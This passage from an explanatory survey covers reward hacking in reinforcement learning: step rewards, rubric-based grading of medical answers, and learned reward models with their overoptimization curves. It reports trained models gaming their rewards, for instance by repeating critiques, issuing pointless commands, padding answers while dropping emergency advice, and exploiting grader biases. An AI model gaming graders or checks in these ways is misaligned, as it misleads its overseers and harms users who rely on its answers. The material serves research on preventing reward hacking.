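Yet on Fine Cut, even the fixed step reward beat the outcome reward alone, and phasing out the step reward led to a score about 45% higher than the outcome reward's. Long attempts contain many good and bad turns, and an outcome reward gives them all the same credit. A judge rated 17% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns as good and 36% as bad. In the three shorter tasks, between 43% and 55% of turns were good and no more than 12% were bad, so giving every turn the same credit did less damage. On those tasks, the phased-out reward averaged 0.568, barely above the outcome reward's 0.559.

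Zhao and colleagues chose when to phase out the step reward after seeing where the fixed version went wrong. A developer with a new task would not know the right time in advance and would have to watch for the two scores to diverge. The four repetitions measure variation between tests, not between training runs. Fine Cut also has no exact measure of success, because language-model judges supplied its outcome score in both training and testing. Some of the improvement there could come from learning what those judges score highly.

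They also tried an even denser signal, a form of on-policy distillation in which a frozen copy of the model received extra information and supplied a target for every token. When the copy received the reference answers, the trained model scored 0.277, about the same as before training. When the copy received suggestions for each turn, the score collapsed to 0.044, and the trained model wrote very little reasoning and often looked at no images. This training used no reward, so the collapse was not reward hacking, but it shows that a very dense signal can still train the wrong behavior, as with the better-informed teachers that Dai and colleagues studied.

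### Repeated critiques and pointless commands

A designer might try to stop unfinished work from earning step credit by giving that credit only when the final result is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* to train models that write a critique of two answers and choose the better one.

They rewarded more than the verdict because a model choosing between only two verdicts can often guess correctly. In their tests, leading models gave flawed critiques with 20–30% of their correct verdicts, and one small model did so with 44%. They gave a wrong verdict a reward of 0 and a correct one a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the critique made the same main points as a human critic's.

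The first version of the bonus measured *recall*, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to write far too many criticisms. If the human made three points and the model listed 30, including those three, its recall was perfect even though 90% of its list was irrelevant. The revised bonus used F1, which also penalizes irrelevant points and would score that list only 0.18 out of 1.

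This worked better at first, and models trained with the bonus began to outperform those trained on verdicts alone after about 70 steps. But in longer runs, the model started repeating the same critiques, its answers became very long, and the bonus rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers responded by telling the judge to check for repetition first. Tying the bonus to a correct verdict evidently did not prevent the problem, because the model could still inflate the bonus on comparisons it got right.

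Coding agents found a similar weakness in *Lean4AgenticRL*, in which Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) divided each attempt into stages, such as finding a fault and testing a repair. A failed attempt earned −1 and a successful one +1. Meeting a stage's goal then added 0.2 in a failed attempt or 0.5 in a successful one, and missing it subtracted the same amount. A language model often had to judge whether the goal had been met. Stage credit alone could never make a step in a failed attempt score higher than one in a successful attempt, because the first earned at most −0.8 and the second at least 0.5 unless it incurred a separate penalty.

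But the protection disappears when every attempt in a group fails. All the differences in reward then come from the stage scores, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out their small size. If half the scores for a stage are −0.8 and half are −1.2, the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the attempts had succeeded and half had failed. The researchers used stage scores in these groups and in groups where at least 75% of attempts succeeded, because the outcome reward provides less guidance in both cases.

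The agent learned to raise its score from the judge with pointless commands, such as printing text or reading the same file again. To stop this, the researchers added programmed checks that could only subtract reward, so the agent could avoid penalties by not repeating itself but could not earn anything from the checks by doing more. After 30 training steps, the agent with these penalties solved 56.0% of the problems in a standard software benchmark, compared with 49.4% without them. The untrained model had solved 44.0%, so training improved the agent even when it exploited the step reward.

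The outcome reward was not a safe alternative here. An agent trained on it alone improved for 15 training steps, then fell back to roughly its starting level by step 20. The researchers suspect that the agent was rewarded for bad steps in successful attempts, but they did not test this.

### When the extra scores help

Density alone does not determine the amount of reward hacking. Designers should first ask whether an agent could keep collecting a proposed step reward without finishing the task. If it could, as with the bicycle and the virtual dogs, even accurate scores can make the wrong behaviour optimal. Potential-based shaping removes this incentive when a designer can write down the reward. For feedback from people, TAMER's approach of ignoring future approval is more suitable, though it relies on the trainer's foresight.

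The quality of the step judge matters most when no exact method can prevent the agent from exploiting step rewards. The judge must remain reliable after the agent has trained against it, which is harder than scoring ordinary attempts well. In the video-editing and critique experiments, the step reward helped at first and did harm later, so a short trial would have made it look better than it was. Comparing the step reward with the outcome throughout training gives some warning, if the outcome measure is trustworthy.

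Longer tasks make it harder for an agent to learn from a final score, but they also give it more opportunities to collect credit for individual steps. The video-editing results favour using step rewards early in a long task and then removing them. For shorter tasks that the agent already completes fairly often, the benefit may be too small to justify giving it another reward to exploit.

Once the step reward is removed, the agent earns reward only by passing the final check. If it can pass that check by ending a program early, as MacDiarmid and colleagues' model did, the later stage of training will reward it for doing so.

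## Checklists that give partial credit

A final check is easier to cheat when it covers only one thing, so designers often make it cover more. A doctor judging a reply to a worried parent might look for correct facts, plain language, the right advice on urgency and a question about the child's age. A *rubric* lists such requirements as weighted criteria. A grader, usually a language model, marks each one as met or unmet, and a formula combines the verdicts into a reward. The agent still gets one score per answer, but a partly successful answer can earn part of the reward.

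### From checklist to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the reward as

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the key, this is an ordinary outcome reward. In their experiments, a language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. An essential criterion had a weight of 1 and an optional one 0.3.

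Rubrics are most useful where no program can check the answer, as with medical advice. Developers could instead train a reward model on human comparisons, but Gunjal and colleagues argue that such models need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length. People can read a rubric and correct it line by line. Rubrics can also supplement an answer key, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise bad reasoning behind a correct result.

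Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training with rubrics gave scores up to 31% higher than training on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. A separate rubric for each question worked better than one generic rubric. The best results came from a judge that read the whole rubric and gave a single score. The weighted sum offered more control, but they warn that it "can be brittle".

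Suppose a rubric for a question about a feverish baby has ten equally weighted criteria, and the critical one is that the answer must say when to seek emergency care. An answer that meets this criterion and four others scores 0.5, while one that meets every criterion except this one scores 0.9. If GRPO compares just these two answers, the mean score is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the dangerous answer gets an advantage of +1 and the safer one gets −1.

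Tripling the weight of the critical criterion narrows the gap, but the dangerous answer still scores higher, at 0.75 against 0.58. The weight would have to exceed 5 to reverse the order. The checklist is complete but gives the critical criterion too little weight. The cleaning robot's proxy had the same flaw, because it valued every room equally when the kitchen was worth more than the other two together.

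### Credit that stronger graders reject

Even a well-designed rubric needs a grader that applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader or a strong one. They compared both graders with a panel of three leading models that were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects but cost much more to run.

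Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had begun to credit since the last check. They calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, went to criteria that all three panel members considered unmet.

| Grader used in training | Medical: new credit rejected by the panel | Science: new credit rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
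| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the new credit the model received was undeserved, according to the panel. The share rose by a similar amount in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, the 7-billion-parameter model improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

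Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three kinds. In 36%, the grader accepted part of a requirement, such as one of two necessary warnings. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, or stated without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of a specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, and those proportions hardly changed during training.

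*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) shows that some graders depend little on whether an answer contains the required content. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had met a criterion and removed everything that met it, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for the criterion in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 70%. When Fan and Yoon instead removed the generic statements and kept the required content, the two models gave credit in 93% and 95% of cases, respectively.

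A faulty grader can do harm even if the rubric stays the same. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to the reward. Each answer earned its ordinary rubric score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Training on medical questions raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, starting between step 68 and step 478. It usually started sooner if the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones.

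### A strong grader with an incomplete list

Mahmoud and colleagues also asked whether accurate grading would be enough. They had the panel compare the original model with the medical model trained using the strong grader. Judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

The judges working without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by about a point. Quality fell roughly half as much with the strong grader as with the weak one, but the strong grader could not penalise faults that the rubric did not mention.

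The rubrics placed 90.2% of their weight on criteria that could be met by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was on criteria that required the grader to verify correctness or check that something was absent. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that facts worth including are easier to list than all the ways an answer can mislead. During training, the share of the first kind that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second kind fell slightly. Its answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. These are correlations from one training run per setting, and the researchers did not test whether adding criteria would have prevented the decline.

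### Making up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but attributes it mainly to adding up scores on the criteria. The study trained Qwen3 models and measured their medical answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, which resemble the criteria used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were withheld from training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. One language model judged both, and it agreed with individual physicians almost as well as other physicians did.

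With the weighted sum, the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that wordiness should not distract the user from seeking emergency care.

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time.

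| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled in weight | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Weighted sum, one appropriateness criterion added | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
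| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups, one appropriateness criterion added | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Length alone does not explain the fall, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. The KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. A judge from another model family gave lower scores throughout but ranked the models in nearly the same order.

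The problem was visible in the reward before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore raise its reward by dropping that advice and mentioning one more item.

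Fine-tuning on example answers had the opposite effect on appropriateness from the weighted sum, raising it to 66.3. The fine-tuned model also scored as high on HealthBench as the one trained with the best rubric reward. Each example was the best of six attempts by rubric score. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of additive scoring, because the fine-tuned model also had complete answers to copy, but it shows that a model can gain coverage without losing appropriateness. Fine-tuning did hurt performance in other subjects, lowering the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a difficult science test by 12 points.

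### Criteria that must hold together

*Conjunctive grouping* gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them:

reward = sum of (group weight × product of the verdicts in the group) ÷ total weight

Suppose the ten criteria for the feverish baby form two groups of five. The answer that omits only the emergency advice now scores 0.5, compared with 0.9 under the ordinary sum, so adding that advice would raise its score by 0.5 instead of 0.1.

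Grouping only partly solves the problem. An answer that meets the five criteria in the critical group and no others also scores 0.5, so the two answers tie. If all ten criteria formed a single group, both answers would score zero and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. When the researchers tried a single group, all the answers received the same reward in nearly two-thirds of the sets that GRPO compared.

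Grouping the medical criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. The full method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short description and adds a *failure clause*, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. It scored slightly higher, at 36.8. Its answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's, because adding material could earn credit from another group.

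The results also depend on the subject. On a common set of general criteria, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered little of the loss. On a literature-research test that rewards breadth, the ordinary sum did slightly better than ProRubric.

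### Missing criteria or additive scoring

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the damage to important failures that the rubric does not mention. Their experiments cannot rule out additive scoring as a cause, because every run used a weighted sum. The verbatim grouping experiment is better evidence because it kept the criteria and changed how they were combined. Across three training runs with each method, the lowest appropriateness score with grouping was 31.9, and the highest with the weighted sum was 28.4. Additive scoring therefore seems to cause part of the damage in medicine.

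The other scoring methods separate the explanations less well. A judge that gives one overall score can mark an answer down for faults that no criterion covers. ProRubric's failure clauses also add prohibitions that the original list lacked, so its results reflect changes to both the scoring and the list's content.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also provides good evidence for the missing-criteria explanation. The researchers added one criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. They do not count the criterion as part of ProRubric because it asks for nearly what the physicians' criteria test. That is a fair reason not to present the gain as a general improvement, but the result still shows that omitting such a criterion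 did harm. The training judge applied the criterion unreliably, so a better judge might have increased the gain.

Adding the criterion to ProRubric gave 43.1, better than either change alone but still 11 points below the untrained model. The two explanations are therefore compatible, but together they do not account for the whole loss. The answer about the feverish baby may illustrate both, since the model could earn credit for extra material and no criterion stopped that material from burying the important advice.

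### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make a rubric harder to exploit by scoring each answer on only part of it. At each training step, they remove a random share of the criteria and calculate the weighted sum from the rest. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A model that learns to put a tidy summary at the top of every answer then earns credit for organisation only some of the time.

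They tested the method with a training judge and a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much per token. Without dropout, the medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, much as the step reward did in the video-editing experiment. Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. These figures are for an 8-billion-parameter model. A smaller model had the largest gain in medicine, 3 points.

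Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best. When 60% were dropped, the medical score was slightly lower than when none were dropped, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers also did worse than using the unchanged rubric.

Random removal works less well when criteria repeat one another. If two criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. *Block Dropout* puts criteria with similar wording into blocks and removes each block as a unit. It raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

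Dropout does little to stop easy criteria from outweighing a critical one. If each step keeps a random five of the ten criteria in the feverish baby example, the answer with the emergency advice still averages 0.5 and the other answer 0.9. The answer with the emergency advice wins on only one of the 252 possible sets of five and ties on 20.

Dropout also slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, and 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the ordinary training at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout, but finding the peak requires a trustworthy judge. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a simpler signal. The model writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the researchers measure how much the probability of those answers falls when the rubric is hidden. In all their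 runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

### Checking for evidence and revising the rubric

*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that remedies like dropout leave the rubric's defects in place, and proposes repairing them before training. Fan and Yoon instead revise the rubric as the model learns. Their method, MetaRubric, also changes how the judge gives credit. For each criterion, the judge gives separate scores from 0 to 1 for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

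credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Suppose a criterion requires the model to ask where a patient lives, but the answer only notes that guidelines vary by region. A lenient judge might give it 1 for satisfaction, but a 0 for coverage would cancel the credit. Since the same judge gives all three scores, Fan and Yoon add a separate check on the open-ended tasks. A small model reads only the answer and uses it to answer multiple-choice questions about the case.

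After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model often fails, and it rewrites unclear criteria. It accepts a rewrite only if the new wording improves agreement with a reference panel and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed.

MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points in three models compared with GRPO and a fixed rubric. But most of that improvement may not depend on the new rubric method, because other versions of the training algorithm came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric on the same test. The comparison used only one training run per setting. Removing the evidence checks lowered one model's score on the harder HealthBench questions by 1.2 points.

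Retraining a model from the start with MetaRubric's final rubric raised its score on those questions only from 8.8 to 9.0, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions to the rubric helped because they addressed the errors the model was making at the time. If so, developers would have to keep finding the model's current errors, using judges more reliable than the one that supplies the reward, instead of writing a better checklist once and reusing it.

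## Does a reward learned from comparisons remove exploitable errors?

A reward model trained on comparisons can generalise wrongly from a limited number of judgments, even when every judgment is sound. It might still avoid the errors people make when they list a rubric's criteria and choose their weights, since it requires neither step.

Researchers can isolate these errors, as Christiano and colleagues did in Pong, by having a program that knows the true reward make the comparisons.

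### Nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without giving them the score. Each agent began by imitating recordings of an expert game tester. It then played for 50 million steps while a reward model learned from comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. A full run used 6,800 comparisons. A program with access to the score made the comparisons in most runs, and contractors made them in a few.

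Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, according to the paper's abstract, although the detailed results list only Private Eye as an exception. In Pong and Enduro the agents outperformed the human expert, which even a perfect imitator could not have done. Agents that learned from comparisons alone, without demonstrations, made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring.

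In Private Eye, adding comparisons to the demonstrations badly hurt the agent's performance. The drop disappeared when the researchers also generated comparisons automatically, by pairing clips of the early agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

An agent trained on the real score, with the same algorithm and demonstrations, did better than the agent trained on the learned reward in seven of the nine games. The gap was widest in Seaquest, at 12,400 points to 500. The agent trained on the score had much more feedback, since the comparisons covered less than 1% of the other agent's experience. But part of the gap in Seaquest arose because comparisons don't show how much better the preferred clip is. As a result, the reward model underrated the large bonus for rescuing divers relative to the small rewards for shooting enemies.

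Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not significantly raise the score in any game, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. They found behaviour that the model overrated, so the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. The models tracked the score well over long stretches of play but were less precise about exactly when the agent earned points, and in some games an agent could exploit that imprecision.

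Agents never exploited the learned reward for long while new comparisons kept arriving, because the judge could rate a bad behavior lower as soon as it became common. Even then, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose. In at least those three games, the successful agents in the main experiment had therefore learned from a faulty reward that the judge kept correcting, so an agent's success in that experiment does not show that its reward was sound.

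### Accurate predictions from the wrong feature

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it correctly predicts comparisons it has not seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a model can pass this test and still reward the wrong thing. Their simulated robots had to touch a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they paired 324 recorded attempts in every possible way, giving 52,326 comparisons, and used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair.

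| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of agent trained on learned reward | Success of agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the agent that did badly received a higher learned reward than the one that did well (277 versus 124 in the feeding task, for instance), so the reinforcement learning algorithm did not cause the poor performance.

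A simple example shows how the feeding robot's mistake could arise. Suppose the true reward falls by 1 for every centimetre between spoon and mouth, and positions are positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The true reward is then −10 for a spoon 10 centimetres in front, 0 at the mouth, and −10 for a spoon 10 centimetres behind, at the back of the head. A model that uses the negative of the position, without taking its absolute value, gives −10, 0 and +10. The two rewards agree whenever the spoon is in front of the face, where nearly all the recorded attempts and those in the test set stayed. Training then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head, where the predicted reward was highest.

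This is another form of the brake-light problem from imitation, and the reaching robot is the clearer example. In its recordings, fast-moving joints correlated slightly with high reward, so the agent folded its arm and spun. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the joints' speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot but didn't help the feeding robot, because there the misleading input was the spoon's position, which any good reward for feeding needs.

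More comparisons helped some tasks much more than others. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with the full set, but success at reaching rose only from 4% to 10%. The scratching robot kept failing until the researchers gave its reward model an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred. In a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, 7,140 comparisons were enough to learn a roughly correct reward. Errors in the learned reward seem worst when the goal combines several inputs in a complicated way and a simpler pattern fits the data nearly as well.

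### New agents trained on an old reward

Developers may want to reuse a reward model, perhaps to train a larger agent or try a better algorithm. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether this works. They trained an original agent alongside the reward model, then froze the reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch.

In tests with a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how much the original agent practised while the reward model was learning, from one million steps to eight million, and kept the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the original agent run better and the new agents run worse. The researchers suggest that an agent which improves quickly gives the judge mostly good attempts to compare, so the reward model learns to separate good running from slightly better running but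 learns little about the early improvements that every new agent must make.

They also built a small grid with two rooms, in which the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely went outside, so few comparisons covered the outer room, and the network's scores there were largely arbitrary. Some new agents found a spot outside with a spuriously high score and earned almost no true reward, while others did better than the originals.

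Both experiments used very simple goals, and the effect of extra practice was not clear in the grid. They still show that an agent's good behaviour, the usual evidence for its reward model, does not establish that the model is good, because the agent may never have visited the places where the model is wrong. Training a new agent on the frozen reward is a stricter test.

### The curve of true against proxy reward

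*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the damage grows as an agent optimizes a learned reward harder. *Overoptimization* means optimizing a proxy so far that the true reward falls. The agents were language models that follow written instructions. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons, served as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels.

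The researchers then optimised against the small models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. They measured how far each method moved the policy from its starting point by

d = √(KL divergence from the initial policy).

The true reward first rose with d and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Two formulas fitted the true reward well:

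best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly errors in the reward model eat into it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With 1,000 answers it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d is 2.43. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the true reward is

2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43) = 0.95.

The same values give the rest of the curve.

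| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β). Halving β would double the height of the peak and move it to d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. In the experiments, larger reward models had smaller values of β in both formulas. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

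Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for why the true reward rises and then falls. If the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, choosing the answer with the highest proxy score selects for both quality and lucky noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above average in true reward. This kind of noise makes progress slower than it looks but never reverses it, so the fall must have another cause. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy moves to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and a reward model that has learned this will continue to give longer answers higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping.

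One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Among 1,000, its top choice was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a negative true score. Among 30,000, it was a pothole that lets water through and damages vehicles. The large model used to provide the true scores also rated this above the sponge, so its scores were fallible too. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

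### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same hump-shaped curve (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

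Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference policy. When the penalty for moving was weak, quality often peaked after the models had trained on only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well when GPT-4's judgments were used in place of the true reward. Penalizing length did not remove this rise and fall, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long answers.

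Larger models declined less. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline under IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever wider one. But developers using DPO had no better warning of a decline than those using a reward model. A trained model's accuracy at ranking the answers in a comparison by its own probabilities was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries.

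### How much more comparisons can buy

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models to measure the effect of data quantity. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each smaller model, the researchers found the top of the curve by choosing among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions.

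The height of the peak grew slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it was slow. Growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, or to its square root, fitted far worse. The pattern held when the researchers added noise to the labels and when they replaced best-of-n with an approximation of reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

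Aouad and colleagues derived this pattern from a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward. Whoever picks the pairs for comparison does not know those rewards or which questions will come later. Then no way of using the comparisons can improve the average reward by more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new question. Take σ = 1 and p = 1%. With 300,000 comparisons the logarithm is 8.7, so allowing more divergence than that cannot raise the ceiling, which is 4.2. A hundred times as many comparisons would lift the ceiling only to 5.2.

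The practical advice is to let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one risks overoptimization. Real training may do worse than these results suggest, because the researchers found each peak using the true reward, which a developer can't do, and selected among finished answers without training a policy.

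### Why an unexploitable proxy is so rare

An incomplete proxy can be safe for the cleaning robot, but not if the robot can choose randomly between behaviours. The proof by Skalse and colleagues is simplest for an agent that picks one behaviour at random at the start and keeps to it.

Suppose a proxy is unhackable and does not give every policy the same score. Then some policy is best on both the proxy and the true reward, and some policy is worst on both. We can rescale both rewards so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Suppose a third policy then scores 0.6 on the proxy but 0.4 on the true reward. A policy that tosses a fair coin and follows either the best or the worst policy scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the coin-tossing policy to the third one raises the proxy but lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable, which contradicts the assumption.

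A weighted coin would expose any other gap between the two scores, however small. An unhackable proxy must therefore give every policy the same score as the true reward after rescaling, and so rank the policies in the same order. The only exception is a *trivial* proxy, which gives all policies the same score, so the agent learns nothing from it.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that make a new random choice of action in each state. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The result still holds if we ignore policies that do badly on the proxy or that behave very randomly. But for any finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a perfect copy of the true ranking.

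A reward model fitted to a limited set of comparisons is unlikely to rank all policies as the true reward does, so learned rewards are almost certainly hackable in this sense. But the definition counts even tiny reversals in the ranking, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. The theorem rules out a proof that a learned reward is safe under any amount of optimisation. Estimating how much harm to expect takes experiments like those of Gao and colleagues.

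### Why a good fit does not guarantee a good policy

A reward model's average error can be tiny because the answers it misjudges are rare, but optimisation then makes those answers common. Suppose a model scores 999 in 1,000 ordinary answers correctly and gives the remaining one, a bad answer, the highest score, so its error rate is 0.1%. If an agent samples 1,000 answers and picks the one with the highest score, it has about a 63% chance of drawing at least one of these bad answers and therefore picking it.

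Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that extra data of the wrong kind doesn't remove exploitable errors from a learned reward. Their abstract example can describe four answers that may contain an invented source, which lowers the score by 1 point, a helpful heading, which raises it by 0.1, or both.

| Answer | True reward |
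|---|---|
| Invented source and heading | −0.9 |
| Invented source only | −1.0 |
| Neither | 0 |
| Heading only | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between the top two answers, so they provide information only about the value of a heading. The other compares "invented source only" with "neither". Judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, so there is a 27% chance that the judge prefers the invented source. If that happens, the reward that best fits the data gives invented sources a positive value, and the agent picks one of the two worst answers. This reward still fits all the comparisons well, and it would fit a test set with the same mixture of pairs equally well. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however many comparisons of headings the researchers add.

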